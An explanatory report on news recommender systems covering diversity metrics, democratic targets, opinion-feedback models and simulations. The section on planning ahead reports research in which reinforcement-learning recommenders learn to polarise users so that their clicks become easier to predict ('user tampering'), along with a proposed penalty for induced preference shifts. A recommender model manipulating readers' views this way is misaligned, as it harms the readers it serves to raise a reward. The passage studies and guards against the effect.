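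Readers are less likely to notice an article further down the page, so RADio can give each article a weight of one divided by its rank. The second article then counts half as much as the first, and the third counts a third as much. A category's share is the sum of its articles' weights divided by the sum of all the weights. If the reader's list has four articles in favour of the motorway and one against, the score without weights is 0.27 wherever the opposing article appears. With weights, the opposing article has 44 per cent of the total if it comes first, which gives a score of 0.05, and 9 per cent if it comes last, which gives 0.40. The pool has no order, so its articles are usually not weighted by rank.

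### Why a low score can be good or bad

Whether a score is good depends on the target. Suppose 80 per cent of the pool favours the motorway, and so does 80 per cent of the list. Without the rank discount, the list scores 0 against the pool, which would satisfy a participatory newsroom, provided that the pool reflects opinion in society. The same list scores 0.27 against an even split, the deliberative target. It scores 0.53 against the reverse of the pool, 20 per cent for and 80 per cent against, so it falls far short of the critical target. An evenly split list would score 0 against the deliberative target but 0.27 against the other two.

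In this example, the target changes with the theory and the aim is always a low score, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed in 2020. RADio's formula for representation always compares the list with the pool, so a critical newsroom aims for a high score instead. This is riskier because the score measures how much the list differs from the pool, but not which view the list favours. If 80% of the pool is in favour of the motorway and 20% is against, a list containing only articles in favour scores 0.33, while an evenly split list scores 0.27. A newsroom that wanted to amplify the minority view and looked only at this score would choose the list that excludes that view.

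A large divergence shows that the recommendations differ from the dataset, but somebody still has to check in which direction. *D-RDW* (2025), a recommender designed for diversity, aimed for large divergences because the articles in its dataset mentioned political parties unevenly. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared six recommenders on data from MSN News, a random selection diverged most on all five measures. By those measures it came closest to the critical targets, although a random selection takes no account of marginalised people. The team rejected the conclusion that a random recommender would suit a critical newsroom.

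### Asking citizens what matters

RADio's targets come from theory. Another approach is to ask the public which stories have value. According to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to poll thousands of people a day about programmes they have watched, and its recommender uses the answers as a weight. At the broadcaster that Vrijenhoek and colleagues visited, survey questions covered whether a programme included certain population groups or several perspectives.

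But people who have chosen to watch a programme are not a cross-section of the country, so in September 2025 James Meese and Kyle Herbertson of RMIT University in Melbourne proposed surveying a nationally representative sample. They plan to collect every article that the Australian site news.com.au publishes in a month. Each headline will be described automatically by how well known the people in it are (judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages), how emotional it is, how surprising its combinations of words are, and how much it resembles clickbait. Software will then group similar articles, and the researchers will sample articles from every group.

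Each respondent will rate some of these articles for personal interest and for public interest, after reading a short description of what "public interest" means. Respondents will also answer questions about their backgrounds and attitudes to civic life. A model will learn how the ratings relate to the headline features, then score articles that nobody has rated. A recommender could use these scores to re-rank articles, perhaps with different weights for groups of citizens with different priorities.

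Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey, so nobody knows whether the scores will work. Using the rated articles to predict scores for unrated ones looks like the most doubtful step. Fame, emotion and surprise seem better suited to predicting attention than importance, and a dull headline about hospital funding might score poorly on all three. The researchers can check this by hiding some rated articles from the model and testing its predictions on them. They also concede that the judgments will not come purely from the public, because they tell respondents what to look for and base the questions partly on Australian law and on RADio.

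### Disputes over the numbers

The most immediate objection to all these measures is that their labels are unreliable. Software can count topics fairly well, but viewpoints are much harder to label. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) reports that no off-the-shelf tool can identify viewpoints, that labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and that non-experts are likely to label inconsistently.

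The MSN test shows how crude the substitutes can be. To measure representation, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted mentions of politicians and parties, so attacking a party counted the same as praising it. To measure alternative voices, they treated anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. That rule would include a bank manager quoted about mortgage rates but exclude a famous Indigenous activist. The team called the rule "largely oversimplified" and had no correct labels to check the software against. These weaknesses seem to have affected the results. Topic calibration, which used the categories supplied with the data, clearly separated the four machine-learning recommenders (0.57 to 0.58) from the random one (0.66), but the measures that relied on labels that were harder to assign showed less distinct patterns.

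Defenders reply that the formula does not depend on any particular labels, so newsrooms can replace bad ones. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), for example, uses frames, the angles from which articles present a subject, such as immigration as an economic or a security matter. Even with better labels, the formula treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party. It also cannot detect a biased pool, because a list that matches a one-sided pool scores 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the list with something outside the newsroom, such as competitors' output or the parties' shares of seats.

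A deeper objection is that a number can replace the value it stands for. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 as the "formalism trap", the mistake of thinking that mathematics can capture the full meaning of a contested social idea. A measure's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. In RADio, "alternative voices" concerns people from minorities. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the same framework, it concerns how the frames of the suggested articles differ from those in the reader's history, so a recommender could score well without quoting anyone from a minority.

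Small technical choices also affect the scores. When the RADio team measured calibration for the same set of recommendations, the average score was around 0.6 with broad categories such as "sports" and around 0.8 with finer ones such as "baseball". An organisation could choose whichever version made it look better. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn of such "ethics-washing", and of outsiders who might learn to game the measures to promote their own content.

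Their answer is to treat the measures as a starting point for discussion. Editors, managers and engineers should decide together which feature to measure, what to compare it with and whether the difference should be large or small. They should then document their reasons and keep using other measures too. This is a good answer as long as the numbers only help people evaluate a recommender. It is weaker if a number becomes the objective, because the system will then be optimised for the number even where it departs from the editorial value. For now, that risk is limited because RADio scores a whole list, so engineers cannot simply add it to a weighted sum that rates articles one at a time. But Vrijenhoek and colleagues hope that the measures will eventually become targets for optimisation, for example through re-ranking.

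Helberger and the RADio team leave the choice of democratic theory to each media organisation, because they think no theory is inherently better than the others. But organisations do not choose freely. Helberger doubts that critical recommenders would develop under normal market conditions, and expects deliberative ones at public broadcasters rather than on social media platforms. If companies decide, most readers will probably get something close to the liberal model, whatever its merits.

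*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that work on news recommenders draws too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores agonism, which treats political conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues agree that their four models of democracy are not exhaustive, but their version of the critical model already has an agonistic element, since it presents political opponents as adversaries rather than enemies.

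A representative survey would give citizens some say in the choice, but averaging their answers could hide minority views, so Meese and Herbertson want to keep separate scores for different groups. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that regulators help several recommenders coexist and that platforms give users more control. Readers could then choose a recommender, although the people a deliberative one is meant to challenge may be the least likely to pick it.

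## Mathematical models of the loop between reader and recommender

A newsroom that has chosen an editorial target still has to predict what will happen once readers react to the recommendations and the system learns from their reactions. A mathematical model can help by representing the reader and the recommender with a few explicit rules and calculating the results. Such models cannot show how real readers behave, but they can show which assumptions are necessary for the loop to polarise readers and how many clicks the newsroom would lose by weakening it.

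### One reader and two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a single reader of a news aggregator. Every article takes one of two sides on one issue, such as immigration. Its position *p* is +1 if it is in favour and −1 if it is against. The reader's opinion *o* lies between −1 and +1, with 0 as neutral. After each article, the opinion changes to

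*o*(*t* + 1) = α*o*(0) + β*o*(*t*) + γ*p*(*t*)

The three weights add up to 1. α is the pull of the reader's initial opinion, β is the pull of their current opinion, and γ is the pull of the latest article. The headline alone can exert this last pull, even if the reader doesn't click.

The probability of a click is ½ + ½*op*, so readers are more likely to click on articles they agree with. Someone with an opinion of 0.2 clicks on 60 per cent of favourable articles and 40 per cent of opposing ones. Someone with an opinion of +1 clicks on every favourable article and no opposing ones.

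The recommender has no information about opinions and uses only clicks. It starts with one article from each side, in random order. From then on, it calculates the share of each side's articles that the reader has clicked on. It shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. With a small ε, it mostly shows the side with the higher share but occasionally tests the other.

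In simulations, one side usually came to dominate, which makes the long run easy to calculate. Suppose the favourable side wins. The average position of the articles is then (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. The reader's average opinion stops moving when the update gives back the value that went in, so *o*\* = α*o*(0) + β*o*\* + γ(1 − 2ε). Since 1 − β equals α + γ, this becomes

*o*\* = [α*o*(0) + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

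The final opinion is therefore a weighted average of the reader's starting point and the articles on offer. The long-run click rate is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)*o*\*

In the simplest form of the feedback loop, the click rate is higher when the reader's opinion is stronger, and the recommender's choices strengthen that opinion.

### What a quota for the other side would cost

Rossi and colleagues treat ε as the recommender's way of learning, but an editor could also use it as a quota for the less popular side. The table gives the long-run average opinion and click rate for an example reader who is mildly in favour, with *o*(0) = 0.2, α = γ = 0.1 and β = 0.8.

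| Share of articles from the other side (ε) | Opinion if the favourable side wins | Click rate | Opinion if the opposing side wins | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.59 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A mild supporter becomes a fairly firm one with a quota of 5 per cent, but ends up closer to neutral than they began with an even split of 50 per cent. Raising the quota from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the final opinion by 0.20 and the click rate by 16 percentage points. A further increase to 50 per cent lowers the opinion by another 0.25 but the click rate by only 9 more points. Most of the lost clicks therefore come from the first increase, which may help to explain why a commercial newsroom would hesitate to introduce a quota.

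The recommender can also settle on the opposing side, even though the reader started out in favour. In this example, about one reader in six will click on the opposing article and not the favourable one when the system first tries both. The recommender then favours the opposing side and starts to shift the reader's opinion towards it. It often switches back, but if it doesn't, two readers who began with identical opinions end up 0.9 apart. When the quota is 5 per cent, only readers with an initial opinion stronger than 0.9 avoid this risk.

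By the same formulas, if articles had no influence on opinion (γ = 0), the reader's opinion would stay at 0.2 and the click rate with a 5 per cent quota would be 0.59. Of the 25 percentage points that personalisation gains over an even split, 9 therefore come from matching the opinion the reader already had and 16 from changing it.

### How far the loop can run

The reader in this example stops at 0.55 because their initial opinion keeps pulling them back. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a loop without this pull. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each item moves the reader a fixed fraction of the way towards it. If the fraction is a tenth, two readers who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.98 and 0.02 after 30 items.

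Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, call a feedback loop degenerate if a person's interests drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They distinguish the drift due to how people respond to repeated exposure from the drift due to the recommender's choices. This distinction matters to a newsroom, which can change only the recommender.

Whether news readers have an anchor and how strong it is therefore matter more than most details of the algorithm. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the final opinion depends on the ratio of γ to α, while β affects only how quickly the reader reaches it. If a single article pulled only a tenth as hard as the initial opinion, the reader in the example would move from 0.20 to 0.26 instead of to 0.55. Rossi and colleagues tried 116 combinations of weights but did not estimate any from real readers.

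### Better ways to fill the quota

De Pasquale and colleagues also tested a quota by having their recommender pick content at random some of the time. In 200 simulations of 100 people over 30 steps, polarisation and engagement both fell as the random share rose, much as in the older model.

They call random mixing crude, since a random article may be irrelevant to the reader as well as unwelcome. They propose requiring a minimum exposure for each viewpoint and letting the system find the most relevant articles that satisfy it. Exposure here means the number of articles from a viewpoint, each weighted by the chance that the reader looks that far down the list. Someone who follows health news could then get an opposing view on hospital funding rather than on fishing quotas. The opinion model above cannot represent this, because its articles differ only in which side they take, so it probably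 overstates how many clicks a well-designed minimum would lose.

A newsroom can also meet a quota over a week instead of on every page. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a rule that compares each article group's exposure so far with its schedule and raises the scores of groups that have fallen behind. Suppose editors want articles with a minority view to get 700 impressions in a week, or 100 a day. If these articles have had 240 after three days, they are 60 behind, and each one gets a bonus proportional to 60. The bonus disappears once they catch up. A weekly quota loses fewer clicks than a per-page quota because demand varies. A news site may have more sports readers at weekends and more political readers before an election, so political articles can gain much of their exposure when more people want to read them.

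A minimum share of exposure may even make up for the relevance it sacrifices if it keeps publishers in business. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, an aggregator has two groups of 100 readers and one group of 10. One publisher suits both large groups, and a niche publisher suits the small one. Ranking by relevance gives the niche publisher less than 5 per cent of all exposure. If publishers tend to give up below 10 per cent, it will probably leave, and the relevance of the small group's best option will fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Guaranteeing every publisher a minimum prevents this, but it also means showing readers a third publisher that nobody likes. Tying the minimum to each publisher's relevance avoids that problem. But De Pasquale and colleagues add that the unpopular publisher might be the only source of some viewpoint, in which case a newsroom could have a reason to keep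 it.

### Why planning ahead can make things worse

None of the recommenders described so far accounts for how its recommendations affect later clicks. Rossi and colleagues' system changes the reader's opinion only as a side effect of repeating what has already drawn clicks. A system that maximises clicks over a long period can gain later clicks by changing that opinion.

To see why, suppose the earlier example also includes neutral explainers, and that a neutral reader clicks on 60 per cent of them but only 50 per cent of articles that take a side. A recommender that compares past click rates will mostly show explainers, and the reader will stay neutral. If it showed only favourable articles instead, the click probability would rise from 50 per cent for the first article to 55 for the second, 59 for the third and 62 for the fourth, which is higher than the 60 per cent for explainers. By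 the seventh article, this approach would have collected more clicks in total than showing explainers, and its click rate would eventually approach 75 per cent. A system that maximises clicks over the next five articles would therefore show explainers, but one that maximises them over the next hundred would show favourable articles and turn the reader into a partisan.

Evans and Kasirzadeh call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of decisions. In their simulation of political recommendations, such a system consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because their clicks were then easier to predict. This can happen without the designers intending it, if they reward long-run engagement and the system's recommendations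 can influence users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before deployment. Designers can then compare that change with one they consider safe, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender for going beyond it. This worked in simulations while still producing engagement. But someone still has to decide which changes are safe, and a newspaper that hopes to inform its readers wants to change some of their views.

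This risk matters because many newsrooms want to replace clicks with loyalty or subscriptions as the target. Contextual bandits, such as the one at The New York Times, normally choose each story for its immediate result, so they are not rewarded for changing a reader to get better results later. De Pasquale and colleagues write that recommenders based on reinforcement learning are still largely experimental. If they become common, a long-term goal could carry more of this risk than a short-term one.

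But planning further ahead can also help. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a short-sighted system that favours whichever group of users is more active, so the other group gets less and less of the exposure and gradually leaves. A system that plans ahead may accept fewer clicks now to keep both groups. Whether planning benefits readers depends on what the system is rewarded for, and on whether it can earn that reward more easily by serving readers better or by changing them.

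### Who presses the like button

Recommenders on social media also learn from likes and shares, and one person's likes affect what others see. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform that ranks items by popularity. A click adds one point to an item's popularity. If the reader also likes or shares the item, it gets a further η points.

The items concern a question with a true answer, such as how much good a vaccine does. Readers' and items' estimates of that answer form bell curves around the truth. Before clicking, readers can see only which side an item is on. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, they may like it if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views are more likely to do so. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance of being a reader who likes items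 is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39 per cent for someone one standard deviation away and 86 per cent for someone two away.

In the long run, the clicks that go to items at position *y* are roughly proportional to

*f*(*y*) × [1 + η*μ*(*y*)]

where *f* is how common such items are and *μ* is how readily they attract likes. If η is zero, clicks simply follow the supply of items, which is concentrated around the truth. As η grows, clicks follow the likes, and these come mostly from people far from the middle. In one set of simulations, Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100. The gap between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8 on their scale, and the average distance from the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement rose too, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to choose a high weight. They suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would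 make a lower weight more profitable.

Unlike in Rossi and colleagues' model, nobody's opinion changes in this loop, and "polarisation" means only that the two sides read items that are further apart. Extreme items also reach moderates, because everyone gets the same ranking. When Germano and colleagues gave the two sides separate rankings, the gap between the sides grew further, but the average distance from the truth hardly changed.

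*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about popularity. Its simulation had 500 people using a service like TikTok, which shows one item at a time. The recommender combined each person's own likes and viewing time with the item's recent likes from everybody. When the personal part counted for more, opinions became more polarised, especially in a population that began near neutral. When popularity counted for more than half, polarisation fell sharply, because one item, usually close to neutral, went viral and drew everyone's opinions towards it.

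The two models differ in who presses the like button. Davidson and Ye's users like items that are close to their own opinion, so moderates like things as readily as extremists do. Since more people are near the middle, items in the middle get the most likes. Germano and colleagues found the same when they made all their readers equally likely to press the button. In that case, raising η reduced the gap between the two sides from 1.8 to 1.3 and the distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7. Germano and Sobbrio had also found, with an earlier model in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018), that popularity rankings can pool what many people know, while personalisation works against this.

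The effect of rewarding likes therefore depends on whether people with extreme views like and share more than others. As evidence, Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of political and other "hard" news came disproportionately from the two ideological extremes. Shares of sport and entertainment showed no such pattern, so their pessimistic result is more plausible for political news. It also applies less directly to newspapers such as Aftenposten, whose popularity scores count clicks rather than likes, which corresponds to an η of zero in the model.

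### A test on Facebook's 2018 update

In January 2018, Facebook began to give more weight to shares, comments and reactions, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Germano and colleagues treat this as a real-world increase in η. They compared Italian adults who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the update, using 26,558 responses to Ipsos surveys from between June 2017 and June 2018.

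Before the update, 36 per cent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate positions of centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more among internet users than among other respondents. The estimate stayed between 4.6 and 5.8 points when the team allowed for age, education, home town and changes over time within each region. The team also reports greater affective polarisation and similar results from American surveys.

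This is consistent with the model, but it is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so internet use stood in for it. People counted as non-moderate if they called themselves simply "left" or "right", which is not very extreme. Facebook's update also made rankings more personal, so even a real effect might not come from the weight on likes. Finally, Italy held a general election in March 2018, and allowing for regional changes does not remove the campaign's effect if it influenced internet users differently from other people in the same region.

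### What happens when the assumptions fail

The easiest assumption to doubt is that every headline moves the reader's opinion. If headlines and articles have no influence, the model no longer predicts that opinions polarise. It still predicts narrow exposure, because the recommender still shows the mild supporter 95 per cent favourable articles, or 95 per cent opposing ones if that side happens to win. Any objection to narrow exposure that does not depend on people changing their minds therefore still applies.

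A less drastic change is to let only the articles a reader clicks on influence the reader's opinion. Rossi and colleagues argue that this could only make the bias stronger, because readers would then filter the news themselves. In the worked example, the change does strengthen the bias under an even split, where the reader ends at about 0.20 instead of 0.10. With a 5 per cent quota, though, the final opinion is about 0.53, slightly milder than the original 0.55. The recommender then accounts for a shift of about 0.33 instead of 0.45, and an editor's quota has a correspondingly smaller effect.

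Restricting content to two sides has a larger effect. Davidson and Ye varied the number of positions content could take. With only the two extremes available, polarisation rose steeply and engagement was above 90 per cent. With three to nine positions, polarisation fell, most of all when one of the positions was exactly neutral. With 11 or more, everybody could find something close to their existing view, and opinions hardly changed. According to Davidson and Ye, Lanzetti and colleagues extended the older model in 2023 to many users and articles of any position, and found that the recommender left the overall spread of opinion unchanged.

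The prediction that engagement pushes people to extremes therefore seems to hold only when the available news is itself extreme. It may fit a referendum campaign covered by partisan outlets better than a newspaper that publishes many shades of opinion and a lot of plain reporting. Editors can also weaken the loop by making sure the pool contains good articles from the middle, without changing the ranking formula. The particular numbers mean little, though. Davidson and Ye made their simulated users highly open to influence, and neutral items could go viral partly because the system counted likes from the whole population together. They suggest that if it also grouped similar users, different items might go viral in different camps.

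Readers may not click mainly on what they agree with, either. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 370 Americans to pick one article from a list of ten on each of four political topics. The articles appeared in random order, with labels showing whether each came from the left, centre or right. In a pooled analysis of 1,328 of the 1,480 choices, the match between the reader's stance and the article's helped explain which article people picked, but the effect was not statistically significant for immigration alone.

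For 204 of the participants, the articles also showed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. These numbers predicted clicks better than either stance or position in the list. The articles with the fewest likes got 7 per cent of clicks and those with the most got 21 per cent. People made only one choice per topic, so D'Ignazi and colleagues could not observe a loop. But their result suggests that popularity may reinforce itself more strongly than agreement does on sites that display such counts.

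If stance had no effect on clicks, the trade-off in the worked example would disappear. The click rate would be 50 per cent whatever the quota, so an editor could balance the two sides without losing clicks. But the loop might remain, because Rossi and colleagues' recommender gives 95 per cent of the space to the leading side no matter how small its lead. A few chance clicks could therefore still make the page favour one side for a while. A rule that responded to the size of the lead would be less prone to this.

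People also click on things that enrage them, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out. If the reader in the example preferred opposing articles, the recommender would supply them and the reader's opinion would drift towards the other side. Once it crossed zero, the reader would prefer articles from the first side, and this balancing loop would keep the opinion hovering around neutral. But this assumes that enraging articles persuade people. If they repel people instead, the same recommendations would make the reader more extreme, and the click log would look much the same in both cases.

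The equations alone cannot show which of these readers is realistic. Simulations can use real articles in place of the two invented sides, and the click formula can be replaced with people's actual behaviour in experiments such as *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025).

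## Simulations built on news and reading data

A simulation of a news site can start from thousands of real articles, which researchers arrange on a map or label by topic and stance. They create artificial readers whose tastes come from surveys, click logs or the researchers' own assumptions. In each round, the recommender picks articles for the readers, a formula determines which ones they open, their tastes may change, and the system retrains on the new clicks. The researchers can repeat the simulation with the same readers and a different recommender, whereas a newspaper can't put real readers through the same period twice.

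*SIREN* (Bountouridis, Harambam and colleagues, 2019) is a free tool that lets newsrooms test recommenders this way. Its map, made from 2,225 BBC News articles, places similar articles close together in five clusters: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. The default settings imitate 30 days on a large American news site, with 100 new articles a day and 200 active readers. Each reader notices up to 40 articles a day, including some that match their interests, some that editors promote and five personal recommendations, and opens about six. Politics gets 85 per cent of the headlines, its share in a 2012 sample of leading American sites. An article loses a tenth of its initial prominence each day.

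In SIREN, readers' tastes can shift when they open an article. A reader who opens one at distance *d* on the map moves a twentieth of the way towards it with probability exp(−*d*²/θ). At the average setting, θ = 0.1, the probability is 41 per cent for an article at a distance of 0.3, but only 0.3 per cent at 0.77, the average distance between two BBC articles. Readers' tastes can therefore move gradually into neighbouring subjects, but hardly ever shift towards distant ones, as from football to tax policy.

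Bountouridis and colleagues compared five recommenders on two kinds of diversity. Long-tail diversity is high when readers open recommended articles that few other people read, and unexpectedness is high when those articles are unlike the ones they have read before. Two kinds of collaborative filtering scored highest on both. One was a very simple method that suggested articles similar to those the reader had already opened. A third kind, which recommends articles that similar readers chose, scored poorly at first but improved on both measures over the month.

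The system's long-tail diversity rose when readers' tastes drifted, but not when drift was switched off. Drifting tastes gathered around the centres of the topics, which made it easier to find readers with similar tastes, so readers opened more of what the system suggested. But the drift also lowered another kind of diversity, because the recommendations of the two leading methods became less unexpected over time.

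### Towards the extremes or towards common topics

*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023) includes political positions, which SIREN's map lacks. It used 40,000 articles labelled by topic and stance, with 8,000 at each of five positions from extremely liberal (−2) to extremely conservative (+2). Its 500 simulated readers were modelled on five groups from a Pew survey, ranging from "solid liberals" to "core conservatives", with "bystanders" in the middle. Each reader first saw 140 articles chosen at random within each topic. The readers then made 40,000 visits, about 80 each, and got five recommendations per visit. The recommender, a matrix factorisation model, was retrained every 200 visits.

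Every group except the bystanders soon read more extreme articles than it had picked from the random selection. This happened even when readers' tastes stayed fixed, because the recommender got better at finding what partisans already preferred. The shift was larger when opening an article also strengthened the reader's taste for its topic and stance.

Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee also report that readers' underlying preferences became more radical, but their measure makes that result hard to avoid. It adds up a reader's preferences without dividing by the total, and every article the reader opens adds to the sum. Someone who always opened six liberal articles for every four conservative ones would score as more and more liberal, even though the mix had not changed. Their result for what people read is more reliable because it uses an average.

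The team then tried calibration, which re-ranks each list to match the mix of stances the reader chose at the start. This slowed the movement but did not stop it. One likely reason is that calibration counts a reader's preference twice. Suppose a reader opens 80 per cent of the liberal articles she sees and 40 per cent of the conservative ones. If the page is evenly split, two-thirds of the articles she opens will be liberal. A calibrated page then offers her two liberal articles for every conservative one, and 80 per cent of those she opens will be liberal.

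SimuLine, the simulator presented in *Simulating News Recommendation Ecosystems for Insights and Implications* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), produced convergence instead. It starts from a week of clicks on the Norwegian news site Adressa, about 1.06 million by 133,765 people. Because those clicks partly reflect what the site displayed, the team reweighted them. They used the resulting patterns to generate 10,000 artificial readers and 1,000 artificial authors, then ran the simulation for 100 rounds. Readers like an article if its relevance and quality exceed their expectations. Their tastes move towards articles they like and away from those they open but do not like. Authors write more about whatever earned likes, and popular authors can produce better work.

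Within about 20 rounds, the readers split into two groups. One group gave the algorithm enough likes to learn from, and its members drifted towards widely shared topics. For one reader in this group, the words closest to their interests changed from "Oslo", "school" and "post office" to "Europe", "time" and "reason". The other group kept their niche interests: they got poor recommendations and liked little, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. Depending on their initial interest, between 37 per cent (finance) and 48 per cent (local news) of readers ended up with the widely shared interests.

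The two results are compatible because SimuLine tracks subjects, whereas Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee track stance. A whole country can read about the same election while each side reads its own coverage.

### The diversity paradox

Several earlier studies found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everybody's attention on the same items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, examined this pattern using Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm music listening by 366, rather than news data. They tested eight recommenders in monthly rounds over two simulated years. They also varied the probability that a person takes a recommended item instead of choosing unaided (the adoption rate) from 0 to 100 per cent.

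At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, clearly for music but only slightly for shopping. Yet each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender and at every adoption rate. Heavy users of recommendations started with more varied consumption, which then narrowed like everyone else's. Comparing only the final results would therefore miss the decline.

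The decline also occurred when nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. When people in this model choose unaided, 40 per cent of the options they consider are things they have already consumed often, and this habit is enough to narrow their choices. The effect on collective diversity depended more on the recommender. In the Amazon simulation, moving from no adoption to full adoption of one recommendation method raised the inequality of sales between products from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that all products sell equally.

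### What editors could change

SimuLine's default recommender has no editor, but the study also tested reserving 20 of each reader's 100 places for breaking news or for promoted topics or authors. It measured how alike readers became by counting the pairs of readers who shared more than a tenth of their likes, and found about 470,000 with the default recommender. Filling the 20 places with breaking news, meaning the most-liked articles of the previous round, raised the number to 5.1 million. Promoting randomly chosen topics, changed every ten rounds, lowered it to 177,000. Promoting randomly chosen authors kept readers most active but raised it to 3.6 million.

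The newsroom's purpose determines whether 5.1 million is a bad result. A newsroom that wants everybody to know about the same major events might welcome it. Promoting topics made reading more varied but earned few extra likes, because the promoted articles were not guaranteed to be good.

Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2021), in *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems*, let managers adjust a site's "most popular" list with a single parameter, γ. The chance that an article gets a place on the list is proportional to *c*^γ, where *c* is its number of clicks so far. Suppose one article has 200 clicks and another has 100. At γ = 1 the first is twice as likely to be picked next, and at γ = 2 it is four times as likely. At γ = 0 their chances are equal, and at γ = −1 the less popular article is more likely to be picked.

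An ordinary top-ten list corresponds to an infinite γ. The tenth article appears on every page and the eleventh on none, even if they are only one click apart. The extra exposure then turns that one-click difference into a large lead. At γ = 1, articles with 100 and 99 clicks have almost the same chance of being listed.

The simulated site resembles nytimes.com or cnn.com, but its articles and readers are synthetic. Everyone gets the same list, so the model concerns which stories become most popular overall rather than filter bubbles. Prawesh and Padmanabhan weigh distortion against accuracy loss and propose an algorithm that keeps adjusting the list as readership changes. Distortion is the extra share of clicks that recommendations give to articles that are already popular. Accuracy loss is the loss from showing less popular articles instead of the most-clicked ones. Because accuracy loss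 treats the most-clicked list as correct, promoting an important but little-read investigation would count as an error. A newsroom with editorial goals would need a different definition of accuracy loss.

### Why the simulations disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from choices that the researchers made before the first round.

| Simulation | How tastes change | What editors do | What the main measure captures |
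|---|---|---|---|
| Bountouridis and colleagues | Drift towards nearby articles | Promote mainly politics | Whether readers open obscure or unexpected recommendations |
| Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee | Fixed, or strengthened by each article opened | Nothing | Average stance of the articles opened |
| SimuLine | Towards liked articles, away from disliked ones | Nothing by default | Overlap between readers, and their interests |
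| Barlacchi and colleagues | Follow habit and popularity | Nothing | How evenly people spread their consumption |
| Prawesh and Padmanabhan | No personal tastes | Set the pull of popularity | Share of clicks that popular articles gain |

The way a simulation models drift determines whether a reader's shift in taste can be reversed. In SIREN, a reader moves only part of the way towards an article and can later move away again. In the version of Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee's simulation where tastes change, opening an article can only strengthen a preference, and preferences never fade. That version also has no equivalent of the pull towards a reader's initial opinion, which limited polarisation in the mathematical models.

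Those readers also never get bored, so they can see the same stance on 80 visits in a row without leaving. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) assumes instead that users end a session when the recommendations become too alike. Because of that assumption, a system designed to prolong sessions in its simulation has to offer variety.

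The choice of measure can reverse a finding about diversity. In SIREN, random recommendations scored almost as badly on long-tail diversity as the most-read list, because the measure counts only recommendations that readers open. They would have scored well on a measure of exposure alone. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person has consumed everything in their history equally often. A listener who has played four artists once each scores 0. If she later has played one artist ten times and nine others once each, she scores 0.43, which counts as less diverse although she has tried more artists. News readers seldom open the same article ten times, so a news version would have to count topics or sources instead.

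The recommender's influence in SIREN is partly a guess. Bountouridis and colleagues set it so that recommendations led to about a fifth of all reading, based on an American figure for email alerts. They also cite a study in which recommendations inside articles accounted for only one in 80 reads. On a site where that figure is more accurate, the recommender would have about a sixteenth of the influence it has in SIREN.

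Princeton CITP's *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* describes a simulation as "a statement about a model and not a real platform". A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee used one to show that retraining a recommender on partisan clicks is enough to make reading more extreme, even if nobody's tastes change. But their simulation cannot show that this happens at a real newspaper, where the two political extremes are unlikely to supply 40 per cent of the articles and editors may choose what appears at the top of the page. Showing that requires measurements on live sites, such as those that found narrowing at a German site.

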